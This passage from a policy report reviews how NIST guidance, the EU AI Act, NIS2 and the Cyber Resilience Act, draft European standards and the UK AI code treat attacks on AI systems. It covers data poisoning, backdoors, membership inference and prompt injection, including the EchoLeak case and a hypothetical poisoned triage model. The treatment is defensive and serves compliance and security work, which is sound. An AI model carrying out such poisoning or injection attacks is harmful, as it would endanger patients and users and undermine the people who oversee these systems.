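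PR.DS-01 does much less about poisoned web pages. A developer that collects 250 bad documents and stores them securely has protected their integrity, but they were already poisoned when it collected them. It is also unclear whether PR.DS-01 covers a patient's letter that a model has memorised. That depends on whether the hospital treats the model's weights as stored patient data, a question on which Hamburg's regulator and the European Data Protection Board disagreed.

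A community profile applies the Cybersecurity Framework to one sector or technology by explaining which of the framework's outcomes matter most for it. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary draft of a profile for AI. It adds priorities and advice to the framework's outcomes in three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the first area concerns attacks on models. The draft describes the Profile as "not meant to replace existing frameworks" and points out that the AI Risk Management Framework already refers readers to the Cybersecurity Framework for security risks.

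The Profile is still unfinished. The comment period closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three online working sessions in April and May, but its *Cyber AI Profile* page still lists only the preliminary draft, with the status "Reviewing Comments". *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants at a January workshop raised the Profile's stability over time and the need for consistent terms. The Profile will be hard to keep stable because advice that names particular attacks dates quickly, but without them it may be too vague to use.

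The "SI" in the title of NIST's page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* stands for "super intelligence". On 29 September 2026 an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, told US departments and agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". Documents that NIST had already issued keep their old wording, according to the page. Anyone searching NIST's publications therefore needs both terms. The order did not change what the guidance covers, so a simple model that predicts when a pump will fail now counts as super intelligence, a term that elsewhere usually means a machine far more capable than any human.

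### Eleven controls for predictive AI

The Cybersecurity Framework leaves organisations to decide how to achieve its outcomes. For specific safeguards, they can turn to NIST's control catalogue, SP 800-53. The current edition, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), had a minor update in August 2025. It contains more than 1,000 controls and enhancements (additions to a basic control), and covers human error and natural disasters as well as attacks. US federal agencies have to use it, though nobody applies every control. NIST provides three starting sets, known as the low, moderate and high baselines, for systems whose failure would do limited, serious or severe harm respectively.

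In January 2026 NIST published an outline of an overlay that adapts the catalogue to predictive AI. Its staff began with the attacks in the agency's own taxonomy and looked for controls that would help against each. They then checked which of these an organisation using the moderate baseline would already have, and wrote extra guidance. The outline gives 11 examples:

| Control | In the moderate baseline? | What NIST adds for predictive AI |
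|---|---|---|
| AC-06, least privilege | Yes | Give training pipelines and AI agents their own accounts, with access only to what they need |
| CM-02, baseline configuration | Yes | Record machine learning libraries, data pipelines and model settings too |
| CM-04, impact analyses | Yes | Check whether a small change alters the model's behaviour |
| RA-05, vulnerability scanning | Yes | Scan at deployment, after major model changes and at set intervals |
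| SI-04(02), automated monitoring | Yes | Watch for poisoning, evasion and attempts to extract information |
| SA-11(02), threat modelling | No | Keep track of weaknesses in the model, datasets and tools |
| SA-15(01), quality metrics | No | Hold back a model that misses its targets, which can include resistance to known attacks |
| SA-15(08), reuse of threat information | No | Apply lessons from earlier AI systems |
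| SC-05(03), denial-of-service detection | No | Watch for harmful inputs and for runaway retraining |
| SC-07(10), prevent exfiltration | No | Test whether outsiders can extract training data |
| SI-03(08), detect unauthorised commands | No | Screen incoming data for system commands, as with SQL injection |

Several of these would help the hospital. If its training pipeline had a separate account, an intruder who took over the pipeline could read the pooled patient records but not the payroll. Recording which libraries each model was built with would help staff find every model that used a compromised library.

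NIST could adapt a control by changing its requirement, which is what an organisation must do and what an assessor checks. It could also suggest a value for a parameter, a blank in the requirement such as how often to scan, or add to the discussion, which explains the control. NIST adds discussion to all 11 controls but suggests a parameter value only for vulnerability scanning, and it changes no requirements. An organisation that already has the five baseline controls could therefore pass much the same assessment as before. The other six would make more difference, because an organisation that followed the overlay would have to add them.

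The outline lists 48 more controls that NIST might include but for which it gives no guidance yet. Two of them, SI-19(06) on differential privacy and SR-04 on provenance, entered the catalogue in 2020, more than two years before NIST said existing guidance did not fully address attacks on machine learning. SI-19(06) calls for adding random noise to the results of calculations, and its discussion already mentions training classifiers. SR-04 covers records of where systems, their parts and the associated data came from.

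Part of the gap that NIST described in 2023 was therefore a lack of guidance on which control to use. The catalogue contained a defence against membership inference, SI-19(06), but did not link it to that attack, and the control is not in the moderate baseline. An overlay can add that link, but it would also need to specify how much noise is enough. The control as written allows both an ε of 100 million, which guarantees no privacy, and the ε of 1 that made the warfarin doses dangerous.

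### Model inversion under "Prevent Exfiltration"

The outline does not mention model inversion by name, but the 2025 edition of Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy classifies it as a form of data reconstruction, with the code NISTAML.032. The outline lists that code under SC-07(10), Prevent Exfiltration. The control also covers membership inference, model extraction and property inference (learning something about the training data as a whole, such as the share of patients with HIV).

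In the catalogue, SC-07(10) requires an organisation to prevent information from leaving without permission and to test for such leaks as often as it thinks necessary. The original discussion is mainly about networks, and suggests looking for malware that contacts an outside server, watching for unusual amounts of traffic and disconnecting unneeded external connections. These checks would not detect the attack on the warfarin model. Each answer is a single dose, which is the model's normal output, and an attacker who has the formula from a journal never contacts the hospital.

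NIST evidently recognised this, because the new text covers the loss of training data "as a function of application usage", meaning through normal use. It advises testers to check whether an attacker can feed in data that makes extraction easier, and to test more often when the data is sensitive. It also quotes the taxonomy's remark that an attacker who already knows more can extract more. This is consistent with EHRMamba2, the hospital model that leaked more when given more of a patient's record. But the remark comes from the taxonomy's chapter on generative AI and is of little help with a formula that outputs a dose.

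An engineer would learn from this guidance that leaks through a model's answers are a security problem and that somebody has to test for them. The guidance does not specify which attack to try, what result would count as a failure or how to fix it, so two engineers testing the warfarin model could both follow the control and reach different conclusions. One might compare the attack with simple guessing and report a serious leak, while the other might compare patients in the training data with other patients and report a small one.

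More useful guidance would name a test and a limit. For membership inference, an engineer could run the likelihood-ratio attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% and reject the model if the attack identifies more than a stated share of members. The remedies would also need to be easier to find. Adding noise comes under SI-19(06), giving less detailed answers would probably come under SI-15 (output filtering), and using less personal data in training comes under SI-12(02). All three are among the 48 controls without guidance, and the mapping currently links risks to controls without explaining what engineers should do.

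Some index entries also need checking. In the outline, NIST gives the denial-of-service control the code for model extraction, although the taxonomy has separate codes for attacks on availability. This may be a mistake, or NIST may have reasoned that a flood of queries can be a sign of either attack. NIST described the list as incomplete and asked readers to point out gaps, including any that would need entirely new controls.

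The corrections may take a while. NIST planned to publish drafts of this overlay and a general introduction by 30 June 2026. When it updated the project page on 20 October, the page still offered only the January outline, so both drafts appear to be late. Later volumes are to cover generative AI, AI developers and agents, and NIST hopes to finish the series in 2027. Until then, a company with an assistant like Copilot has to choose controls from the general catalogue itself, much as Reddy and Gujral did for EchoLeak.

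### Privacy Framework 1.1

Model inversion may fit better under privacy than under exfiltration, because an inference can cause harm without anyone taking a record. In 2019 NIST's big data group said it had lacked the time to explore the privacy risks of authorised data processing. NIST's voluntary Privacy Framework, published the following year, covers those risks. NIST released a draft of version 1.1 in April 2025 (NIST, 2025) and published the final version on 8 December 2026 (NIST, 2026).

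Pogorelec (2026), in *NIST updates privacy guidance on how AI can infer sensitive details*, describes the five functions of NIST's privacy guidance: identifying data and risks, assigning responsibility, managing how the organisation uses data, telling people about that use, and protecting the data. One of NIST's examples is a smart electricity meter that records power use in enough detail to show what people are doing at home. The company can read the meter lawfully, without any breach, and still learn things its customers would rather keep private. This problem already arises in ordinary analytics. The guidance's new section on AI covers models that infer sensitive details about a person, training on data that people did not agree to share, and biased decisions.

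A team using the framework considers how likely a problem is and how much harm it would do. It might then collect less data, restrict a new use or drop a feature. For the warfarin formula, the team would have to weigh better doses against the chance that an employer infers someone's genes. SC-07(10) doesn't address that trade-off, which matters even if Frank McSherry is right that no patient's record has leaked, because the employer could still misuse the guess.

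The April 2025 draft was more specific about attacks. According to the National Law Review, it named data reconstruction, membership inference and prompt injection as ways an AI system could reveal information about people. Naming them helps a privacy team know what to ask, but the team would still need the kind of test that the overlay lacks.

### A new edition of the attack taxonomy

The overlay's attack codes come from a taxonomy that is being revised. On 9 November 2026 Vassilev and colleagues released a draft of the next edition, with comments due by 18 December. The draft classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. NIST (2026) says the new edition concentrates on AI agents and includes a separate index of attacks on them.

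This is a sensible priority because an attacker can do much more damage through an agent than through a simple chatbot. Shared names also make it easier to hold suppliers to their promises. For example, a hospital can compare answers from different companies if it asks for tests of membership inference, as the taxonomy defines it, rather than "privacy testing", which suppliers could interpret in almost any way. If the codes change in the final edition, NIST will have to update the overlay to match.

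### The argument from Gödel

In June 2026, NIST announced what it described as a mathematical proof by Apostol Vassilev, the taxonomy's lead author, that no finite set of guardrails can be "universally robust" against adversarial prompts. Such prompts get a model to do something its operator forbids. The argument draws on Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent set of rules leaves some true statements unproved if it can express basic arithmetic and a computer could list the rules.

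Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, represents guardrails as a checker, C. It examines a statement T and a possible proof p, and returns 1 only if p proves T. The main theorem is that for every checker there is a true statement T such that

C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p.

Vassilev first assumes an ideal system with unlimited computing power that accepts prompts of any length. The set of forbidden prompts is then infinite, because an attacker can always make a longer one by adding a harmless sentence about the weather. The proof adapts a 1974 version of Gödel's theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin:

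1. Choose a number n and let T be the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits".
2. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. T must therefore be true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker confirms T for some x, and then outputs that x.
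4. This program has a fixed part plus about log₂ n bits to write down n. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits and n is a million, the whole program takes about 10,020 bits.
5. If the search succeeded, a program of 10,020 bits would have output a prompt that supposedly needs more than a million. That is a contradiction, so the checker can never confirm T, although T is true for infinitely many prompts.

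This shows that the checker cannot prove certain facts about how long a program must be to output a prompt. A guardrail does not need those facts to classify a request for bomb-making instructions as forbidden, and the proof does not show that it will fail to do so. Vassilev defines the forbidden prompts as those that the operator's policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so the system already stops the prompts in the proof.

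A chatbot that refuses every request is a simple counterexample to NIST's wording, because it has a finite set of guardrails and no prompt can get past them. So is a hospital chatbot that accepts only 50 prewritten questions and gives prewritten answers. A theorem about real chatbots would have to assume that the system must answer a wide range of useful requests, which this proof does not.

Real models accept only a limited amount of text, so Vassilev offers a second theorem for them. One part of its proof considers the case where short programs can output every forbidden prompt. T is then false, and the checker is right not to confirm it, yet Vassilev counts this as satisfying a theorem about truths that the checker misses. The practical point made alongside it is much stronger. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and accepts a million tokens at a time, the number of possible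 full-length prompts is

100,000^1,000,000 = 10^5,000,000.

Nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of them, and most dangerous requests can be reworded in a great many ways.

A different theorem, proved by Henry Gordon Rice in the early 1950s, gives better support for part of NIST's conclusion. It shows that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will behave in a particular way, except in trivial cases. If an agent will run any code a user gives it, and memory is unlimited, as the theorem assumes, then no filter can block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. The operator has to let some harmful programs through, block some harmless ones, or both. An operator who can tolerate many false alarms could still block anything doubtful.

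### What follows for certification

NIST's practical advice does not depend on the proof. Vassilev recommends that organisations keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails when they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Copilot's history supports this advice, since researchers found the ReLeak attacks after Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak.

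A one-time certificate for a chatbot's guardrails can therefore show only that certain testers, using certain methods, failed to break a particular version by a particular date. It should name the version and the tests, and lapse after a set period or when the developer changes the model or connects it to new tools. NIST proposes vulnerability scanning at deployment, after major changes and at regular intervals, and the same schedule would suit certificates well. This schedule is the only parameter suggested in the overlay's 11 examples.

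A certificate can stay valid longer if the safeguard it covers does not depend on recognising an attack. If ordinary code prevents an assistant from sending email without a person's approval, an inspector can check that code, and no prompt will change it. The finding holds until somebody alters the software, as it would for a database that uses parameterised queries. Vassilev's definition of guardrails includes approval steps and access limits, but the argument that prompts can be reworded endlessly applies mainly to safeguards that interpret language.

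NIST offers less guidance on recovery so far. In May 2026 it held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists as future work an update of SP 800-61, its guide to responding to cyberattacks, and better ways to collect evidence and share information. Evidence will be especially hard to collect after extraction attacks, which leave few traces in the logs.

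Vassilev's stated goal is to make finding a new attack too expensive for attackers. An operator can raise that cost by searching for weaknesses before attackers do. But many products share the same underlying model, so an attacker who finds a working prompt for one may be able to use it against the others and spread the cost over many victims. A small hospital may then face attacks that would not have been worth developing for it alone.

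## The EU AI Act and Europe's cybersecurity laws

NIST's guidance on attacks against AI is voluntary for most organisations. The EU's AI Act is binding and covers some of the same attacks. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Article 15 lists data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks. Regulators will be able to fine a company that fails to protect against them up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But no company has to comply with Article 15 yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed it by a year or more.

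### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 applies to providers, which are usually the companies that develop an AI system and sell it under their own name. They can be based anywhere if they sell in the EU, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) makes clear. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, their systems must withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change how they work. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control:

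- data poisoning
- model poisoning (attacks on ready-made components used in training, such as a base model)
- adversarial examples (inputs designed to make the model err)
- confidentiality attacks
- flaws in the model.

Prompt injection is not on the list. An instruction hidden in a referral letter could count as an input designed to cause the model to make a mistake, but a regulator or court would have to accept that reading.

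Article 15 covers only "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first is systems for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as sorting job applications, scoring people's credit and ranking emergency patients by urgency, unless the provider documents that its system poses no significant risk. The second is products that already need an outside safety inspection under laws listed in Annex I, such as many medical devices, if AI is the product itself or one of its safety components. The Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*. A general office assistant like Copilot is normally in neither group, so a leak like EchoLeak would not breach Article 15.

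The law firm Lewis Silkin notes in *AI contracts* that the word "appropriate" makes the duty partly a matter of proportion. Article 15 sets no value of ε for differential privacy, no required test and no limit on how often an attack may succeed. Its provision requiring the Commission to encourage ways of measuring accuracy and robustness does not mention cybersecurity. Two companies could therefore train similar models on patient records, one with differential privacy and one without, and both argue that they had complied.

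The Act leaves the detail to technical standards, which are easier to revise than the law itself, but the most relevant standard is not finished. A more exact law would have become outdated quickly. For example, if lawmakers had capped the percentage of poisoned training data in 2024, the finding a year later that 250 documents can backdoor models of very different sizes would have undermined the cap.

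### Why the EU postponed the rules

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It delayed the rules for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for Annex I products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The two main reasons for the delay were that the standards were unfinished and that many countries had not set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

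A company that sells the first copy of a system before the relevant date can keep selling identical copies afterwards without complying, until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. It is unclear whether retraining a model on cleaned data would count as a significant change. If it did, a company that found its old model had been trained on poisoned data would have a reason to work around the problem rather than retrain.

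The amendment also lets the Commission limit Article 15 and other requirements for products whose own safety laws protect people equally well. The Commission has until August 2027 to set these limits, so makers of medical devices may not know exactly what they have to do until a year before the deadline.

### The most capable general-purpose models

Different rules apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, developers of these models must test them against attacks, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and adequately protect the models and the computers that hold them. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. Developers of models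 released before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, adds some detail to the Act's requirements. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter state which attackers they intend to keep out, including at least insiders and criminals without government backing. They also agree to restrict access to unreleased weights, commission outside security tests and report a serious security breach within five days. The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

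A developer can use the code to help show that it has met its duties, provided the Commission has judged the code adequate. However, signing the code does not create a legal presumption of compliance, according to the European Union's explanation of the amendment.

These security duties mainly address theft and sabotage. They would do little to protect a patient whose letter a model had memorised, because someone could extract the letter without stealing the model's weights. The patient would have to rely mostly on data protection law.

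### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU also has general cybersecurity laws that apply to AI. The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, from baby monitors to accounting software. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must sell these products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, protect the data the products handle, and provide security updates. These requirements also cover any AI model inside such a product. A chatbot that people use only through a website will often fall outside the Act because it is a service.

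Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, which should include a backdoor in a model.

Some products, such as recruitment software that an employer installs on its own computers, are both high-risk AI systems and subject to the Cyber Resilience Act. The July 2026 amendment added a paragraph to the AI Act confirming that compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act can count as compliance with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The manufacturer's official declaration must show that the product reaches the level of protection Article 15 requires. A manufacturer that encrypted the CVs and fixed ordinary bugs but ignored poisoning would therefore not meet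 the requirements.

This route does not cover accuracy and robustness, which Article 15 also requires. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that researchers use "robustness" to mean resistance to unwanted changes in a model's output, whether or not an attacker causes them. Article 15 deals with errors and faults in one paragraph and attackers in another. But a mislabelled training record can do the same damage whether someone entered it by mistake or deliberately, and the company may never find out which. It would therefore be sensible to run the same checks for both.

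### The NIS2 Directive

The NIS2 Directive regulates organisations rather than products. It covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, banking and health, along with some smaller ones. It takes effect through each country's own laws, and many countries missed the October 2024 deadline for passing them.

Covered organisations must manage risks to their network and information systems with measures such as access control, backups and incident response plans. They must send national authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of the notification. Anything that compromises the integrity of data or a service counts as an incident, so a poisoned model that gives wrong answers should qualify even if the hospital's computers are running normally.

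NIS2 also requires organisations to consider the security of their direct suppliers. This covers only part of the AI supply chain. For example, a hospital might buy a model from a company that bought the training data from a second company and the base model from a third.

*Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* (Polemi and Praça, 2023), a report for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, recommends that organisations first secure the computers and networks that host the AI, then add measures specific to AI, and then add measures for their own sector. Polemi and Praça also surveyed national authorities and found that few were ready to oversee the security of AI. Three years later, delays in setting up such authorities helped persuade the EU to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

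### ENISA's argument that AI is software

In an earlier ENISA report, *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023) argued for relying on existing standards. They reasoned that AI is in essence software, so "what is applicable to software can be applied to AI" if someone explains how. They were referring to ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002 on information security and ISO 9001 on quality management.

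Data poisoning was one of their examples. Quality standards already contain measures against data manipulation but do not mention poisoning. New guidance could explain that poisoning is a form of manipulation and that the same measures help. They do help against an intruder who edits a stored dataset, but much less against someone who publishes bad web pages for a developer to collect.

Bezombes and colleagues did not claim that the approach was complete, and several of the limits they named are serious:

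- ISO/IEC 27001 applies to an organisation, not to a particular system. A company could hold a valid certificate and sell a model that it had never tested for membership inference.
- Existing standards did not fully deal with tracing where data and AI components came from, although most threats depend on it.
- Machine learning always makes some mistakes, and nobody can test every possible input. Standards lacked the measurements and test procedures needed to tell an ordinary mistake from an attack.
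- Research on poisoning and adversarial examples was still too immature for firm standards.
- No standard adequately described the skills that people need to inspect AI systems, so a poorly qualified inspector might approve a bad one.

Bezombes and colleagues were also assessing a narrower law, the 2021 draft, whose Article 15 mentions poisoned training data, adversarial examples and model flaws, but not model poisoning or confidentiality attacks. Confidentiality attacks are among the hardest to fit into their argument, because ordinary software rarely reveals the data its developers worked with.

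Their argument is right about most of the systems around a model, including storage, accounts, networks and updates. It is weaker for attacks on what the model has learned, as they largely concede in their own list of limits. The newer standards reflect this division, leaving conventional security to existing standards and covering only what is specific to AI.

### The European standard for AI cybersecurity

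Companies can comply with the AI Act without following a technical standard, but following one can make compliance much easier to prove. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, once the Commission has approved a standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a company following it meets the requirements the standard covers.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are developing prEN 18282, the draft standard meant for Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The text appears in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The draft has measures against each attack in Article 15, arranged under the law's headings of prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. It also has rules for testing and documentation, and a clause on generative AI.

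The draft's definitions settle some questions that the Act leaves open. They count model inversion, membership inference and model extraction as confidentiality attacks, even when these work through a system's normal outputs. A company following the draft therefore could not dismiss an attack just because the attacker was a paying customer. The draft also defines prompt injection, whether a user types it directly or it is hidden in a document.

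Its definition of data poisoning is broader than usual because it includes tampering with data that a finished system looks up while answering. Under this definition, the instructions that Pliny says Qwen found online could count as both data poisoning and prompt injection.

CEN and CENELEC promise objective criteria for deciding whether a safeguard is good enough. But they let a provider replace a technique that is "not reasonably attainable" with another measure, as long as the provider justifies the choice in its documentation. This is fair when the techniques are immature, though it restores some of the uncertainty the standard should remove. All the testing rules, including those for poisoning, adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks, take up only about four pages, so they probably leave testers considerable freedom.

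The public consultation on the draft standard ran from 15 May to 14 July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026). Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act standards*, an official list from Luxembourg, still shows it as under development. A companion standard on quality management, EN 18286, became a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers how a company organises its work, not how to resist an attack.

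To save time, the standards bodies decided in 2025 that AI standards could skip the final vote if the consultation went well. Comments from the consultation would then wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The law firm CMS reports that several members of the committee warned that rushing could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. A known security weakness could stay in the first version, and companies could rely on that version until it was replaced. The main safeguard against this is the Commission's review before it lists a standard.

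### ISO/IEC 27090

ISO/IEC (2026) published the international standard ISO/IEC 27090, on security threats to AI systems, on 14 October 2026 after about four years of work. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, the standard gives about a page of advice on each of at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, membership inference, model theft and prompt injection. Each entry covers the attack, its possible consequences, and how to detect and limit it.

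This is much of the guidance that Bezombes and colleagues wanted in 2023. However, following the standard does not give a company the legal presumption, because it is not a harmonised standard listed under the AI Act. ISO27001security also criticises it for concentrating on deliberate attacks by outsiders and largely ignoring accidents and dishonest staff. Another criticism is that it deals more with threats to an AI system's owner than with threats to users and other people, such as a patient whose diagnosis leaks, although its measures against membership inference would still help that patient.

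### A triage model poisoned through a supplier

Suppose a company sells hospitals a model that ranks emergency patients by urgency. It trained the model partly on patient records from a data supplier. An attacker had broken into the supplier's systems and added a few hundred false records, in which patients with chest pain who took a certain rare drug were never marked urgent. Later, a patient with chest pain who takes that drug waits four hours in an emergency department and suffers permanent heart damage.

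The model is high-risk for two reasons. Emergency triage is on the Annex III list, and software that helps to decide on treatment is usually a medical device that needs an outside inspection. When both apply, the July 2026 amendment requires the company to follow the inspection procedure for medical devices, but it does not specify which of the two starting dates applies. The company should plan for the earlier one, 2 December 2027, because the model's use is on the Annex III list whether or not the model is also a medical device.

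The table shows the main duties and reports. It assumes that the company first sells the model after that date.

| Law | Who has duties | From when | Who must hear about the incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device rules | The company | May 2021 | The medical device authority, within 15 days, or 10 after a death or an unexpected serious decline in health |
| NIS2 | The hospital, and probably the company, if large enough | When the country's own law took effect | The national cybersecurity authorities, starting within 24 hours if the incident is significant |
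| AI Act, rules for users | The hospital | 2 December 2027 | The company at once, then any distributor and the AI regulator |
| AI Act, Article 15 and data rules | The company | 2 December 2027 | The AI regulator, but only if the incident breached fundamental rights, because the medical device report covers physical harm |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Nobody, because medical devices are exempt | – | Nobody |

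If the incident also exposed or altered records about real patients, the GDPR may require a separate report to the data protection regulator.

The hospital must follow the company's instructions for using the model and stop using it if it seems dangerous, according to Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*. The hospital did not choose the training data and could hardly have found the false records. If it had trained the model itself, it would probably have had the company's duties as well.

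The attack's success does not by itself mean the company broke Article 15. A regulator would look at whether the company had checked where the records came from, searched for suspicious patterns and tested the finished model. A matching checksum from the supplier would be weak evidence, because the records were already false when the checksum was made.

The Act is harder to apply to the supplier of a dataset. The amended Act requires a written agreement between the company and anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or component for a high-risk system, and adds fines for ignoring this requirement. The list does not mention datasets, so the supplier could argue that it is exempt. The company should therefore include a duty to report break-ins in its contract with the supplier. It would have no such contract for a dataset it downloaded free from the web.

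The company might also have no duties under Article 15, depending on when it first sold the model. If it sold the first copy in November 2027, it could sell the same model to a private hospital in 2029 without having to comply. For a model intended for public hospitals, it would probably have until August 2030 to comply. The medical device rules and NIS2 would still apply, so somebody would have to report the patient's injury.

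Most of these reports depend on someone noticing harm. If the company found the false records during testing and removed them before release, it would probably not have to tell any of these authorities. The supplier may have sold the same records to other companies, and unless their contracts required a warning, those companies might not learn of the problem until one of their own patients was hurt.

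## The UK code of practice and rules in Singapore and China

NIST adapted its existing control catalogue to address the differences between AI and ordinary software. The UK government instead wrote a separate, voluntary document, the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). It supports this decision by citing NIST's own list of those differences, in Appendix B of the AI Risk Management Framework. The code gives four examples of what sets AI apart: data poisoning, indirect prompt injection (as in EchoLeak), the way organisations manage data, and "model obfuscation", which it does not define.

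The two approaches differ less than they seem to. The UK government calls the Code an addendum to its general code for software, and many of the provisions are ordinary security measures with AI examples added.

### What the Code requires

The 13 principles follow the life of an AI system:

| Stage | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design | 1. Make staff aware of AI threats<br>2. Design for security as well as performance<br>3. Evaluate threats and manage risks<br>4. Enable human responsibility |
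| Development | 5. Track and protect assets<br>6. Secure the infrastructure<br>7. Secure the supply chain<br>8. Document data, models and prompts<br>9. Test the system |
| Deployment | 10. Inform and support users and others affected |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide security updates<br>12. Monitor the system's behaviour |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly |

Most duties under the Code fall on developers, who create or adapt a model, and system operators, who put it to use. A hospital that trains a model for its own wards is both a developer and a system operator. A third group, data custodians, controls permissions for the data and maintains its integrity. The data supplier in the triage example would probably belong to this group. Companies that only resell models and academics whose systems stay in the laboratory are probably outside the Code.

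An organisation that claims to follow the Code has to meet every provision containing the word "shall". Those with "should" are recommendations. The difference matters for training data, weights and prompts:

| Subject | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Protect sensitive data, check and clean inputs, and document where public data came from | Record the address of each web page and when the developer collected it |
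| Weights | Give confidential weights proportionate protection, and publish hashes of model components supplied to others | Test whether outputs let users reconstruct private parts of the model or its training data |
| Prompts | Include prompts in the system's audit trail | Log every change to the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) |

The test for leaks through a model's answers is therefore optional. Developers and operators must analyse threats, but the Code only recommends that they include model inversion and membership inference in that analysis. Like NIST's control on exfiltration, the Code sets no pass mark.

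The UK code's most useful requirement against prompt injection is in principle 2, under which developers and operators must give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems. This fits the National Cyber Security Centre's later advice to limit what a system can do.

The UK government accepts that a developer will probably discover poisoned public data only after training, "if at all", so the Code's approach to poisoning concentrates on records. If a researcher publishes the addresses of 250 poisoned pages two years after a model's release, a developer with a log can search it for those addresses. The dates in the log also help, because a page on an expired domain may have been harmless until somebody bought the domain.

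At about 100 bytes per entry, such a log would need 100 gigabytes for a billion pages, which fits on a laptop. Making the most useful details optional seems odd when recording them takes so few resources compared with training a large model. But a log can't reveal poisoned data that nobody has reported, and it doesn't change the model's weights.

### What respondents wanted

The government consulted on a draft between May and August 2024 and received 123 responses. According to its *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), 80% of the 116 respondents who answered the main question supported a voluntary code that would become the basis for a global standard. Another 11% opposed it and the rest didn't know. Support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%.

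The opponents wanted different things. Some thought a new standard was unnecessary, while others wanted binding requirements immediately.

The 80% also counts responses, not companies, and many responses came from trade bodies with numerous members each. techUK (2024), which represents British technology companies, reported that most of the members who contributed to its response saw no need for a new national code. They wanted the government to encourage companies to apply existing standards to AI, then look for gaps. NIST is taking a similar approach. But the ENISA report of 2023 had already found a gap in tracing where data came from, which the Code's documentation rules address.

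Respondents were less sure about the level of detail. 45% thought the draft had enough detail to improve security, 32% thought it didn't, and 23% didn't know. The government described the 45% as a majority, although it was less than half, and put the extra detail in a separate implementation guide. It also cut back the provisions on testing after some respondents objected that there was no agreed international framework for red teaming, in which testers act as attackers.

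Other changes strengthened the Code. At respondents' suggestion, the government added the thirteenth principle, on disposal, and the recommendation to test whether outputs reveal training data.

Of the 65 organisations that answered a question about costs, 62% expected financial or other effects, but very few supplied figures. The government argued that a successful attack would cost more than good security. That may be true for many companies, but the consultation produced little evidence for or against it.

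The government declined to make the Code binding, citing support for its plan. This is a weak reason, because someone who wants a binding law could still welcome a voluntary code as a first step. Some respondents did want the requirements to become mandatory later.

### From a British code to a European standard

The government planned from the start to turn the Code into an international standard. It took the text to ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, because industry has a large role there, its process is usually fast, and its standards are free.

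ETSI published technical specification TS 104 223 in April 2025, less than three months after the UK Code. UKAuthority reports that the specification has 13 core principles and 72 "trackable" ones. The Code also has 13 principles and 72 numbered provisions in total, so ETSI seems to have kept the Code's structure.

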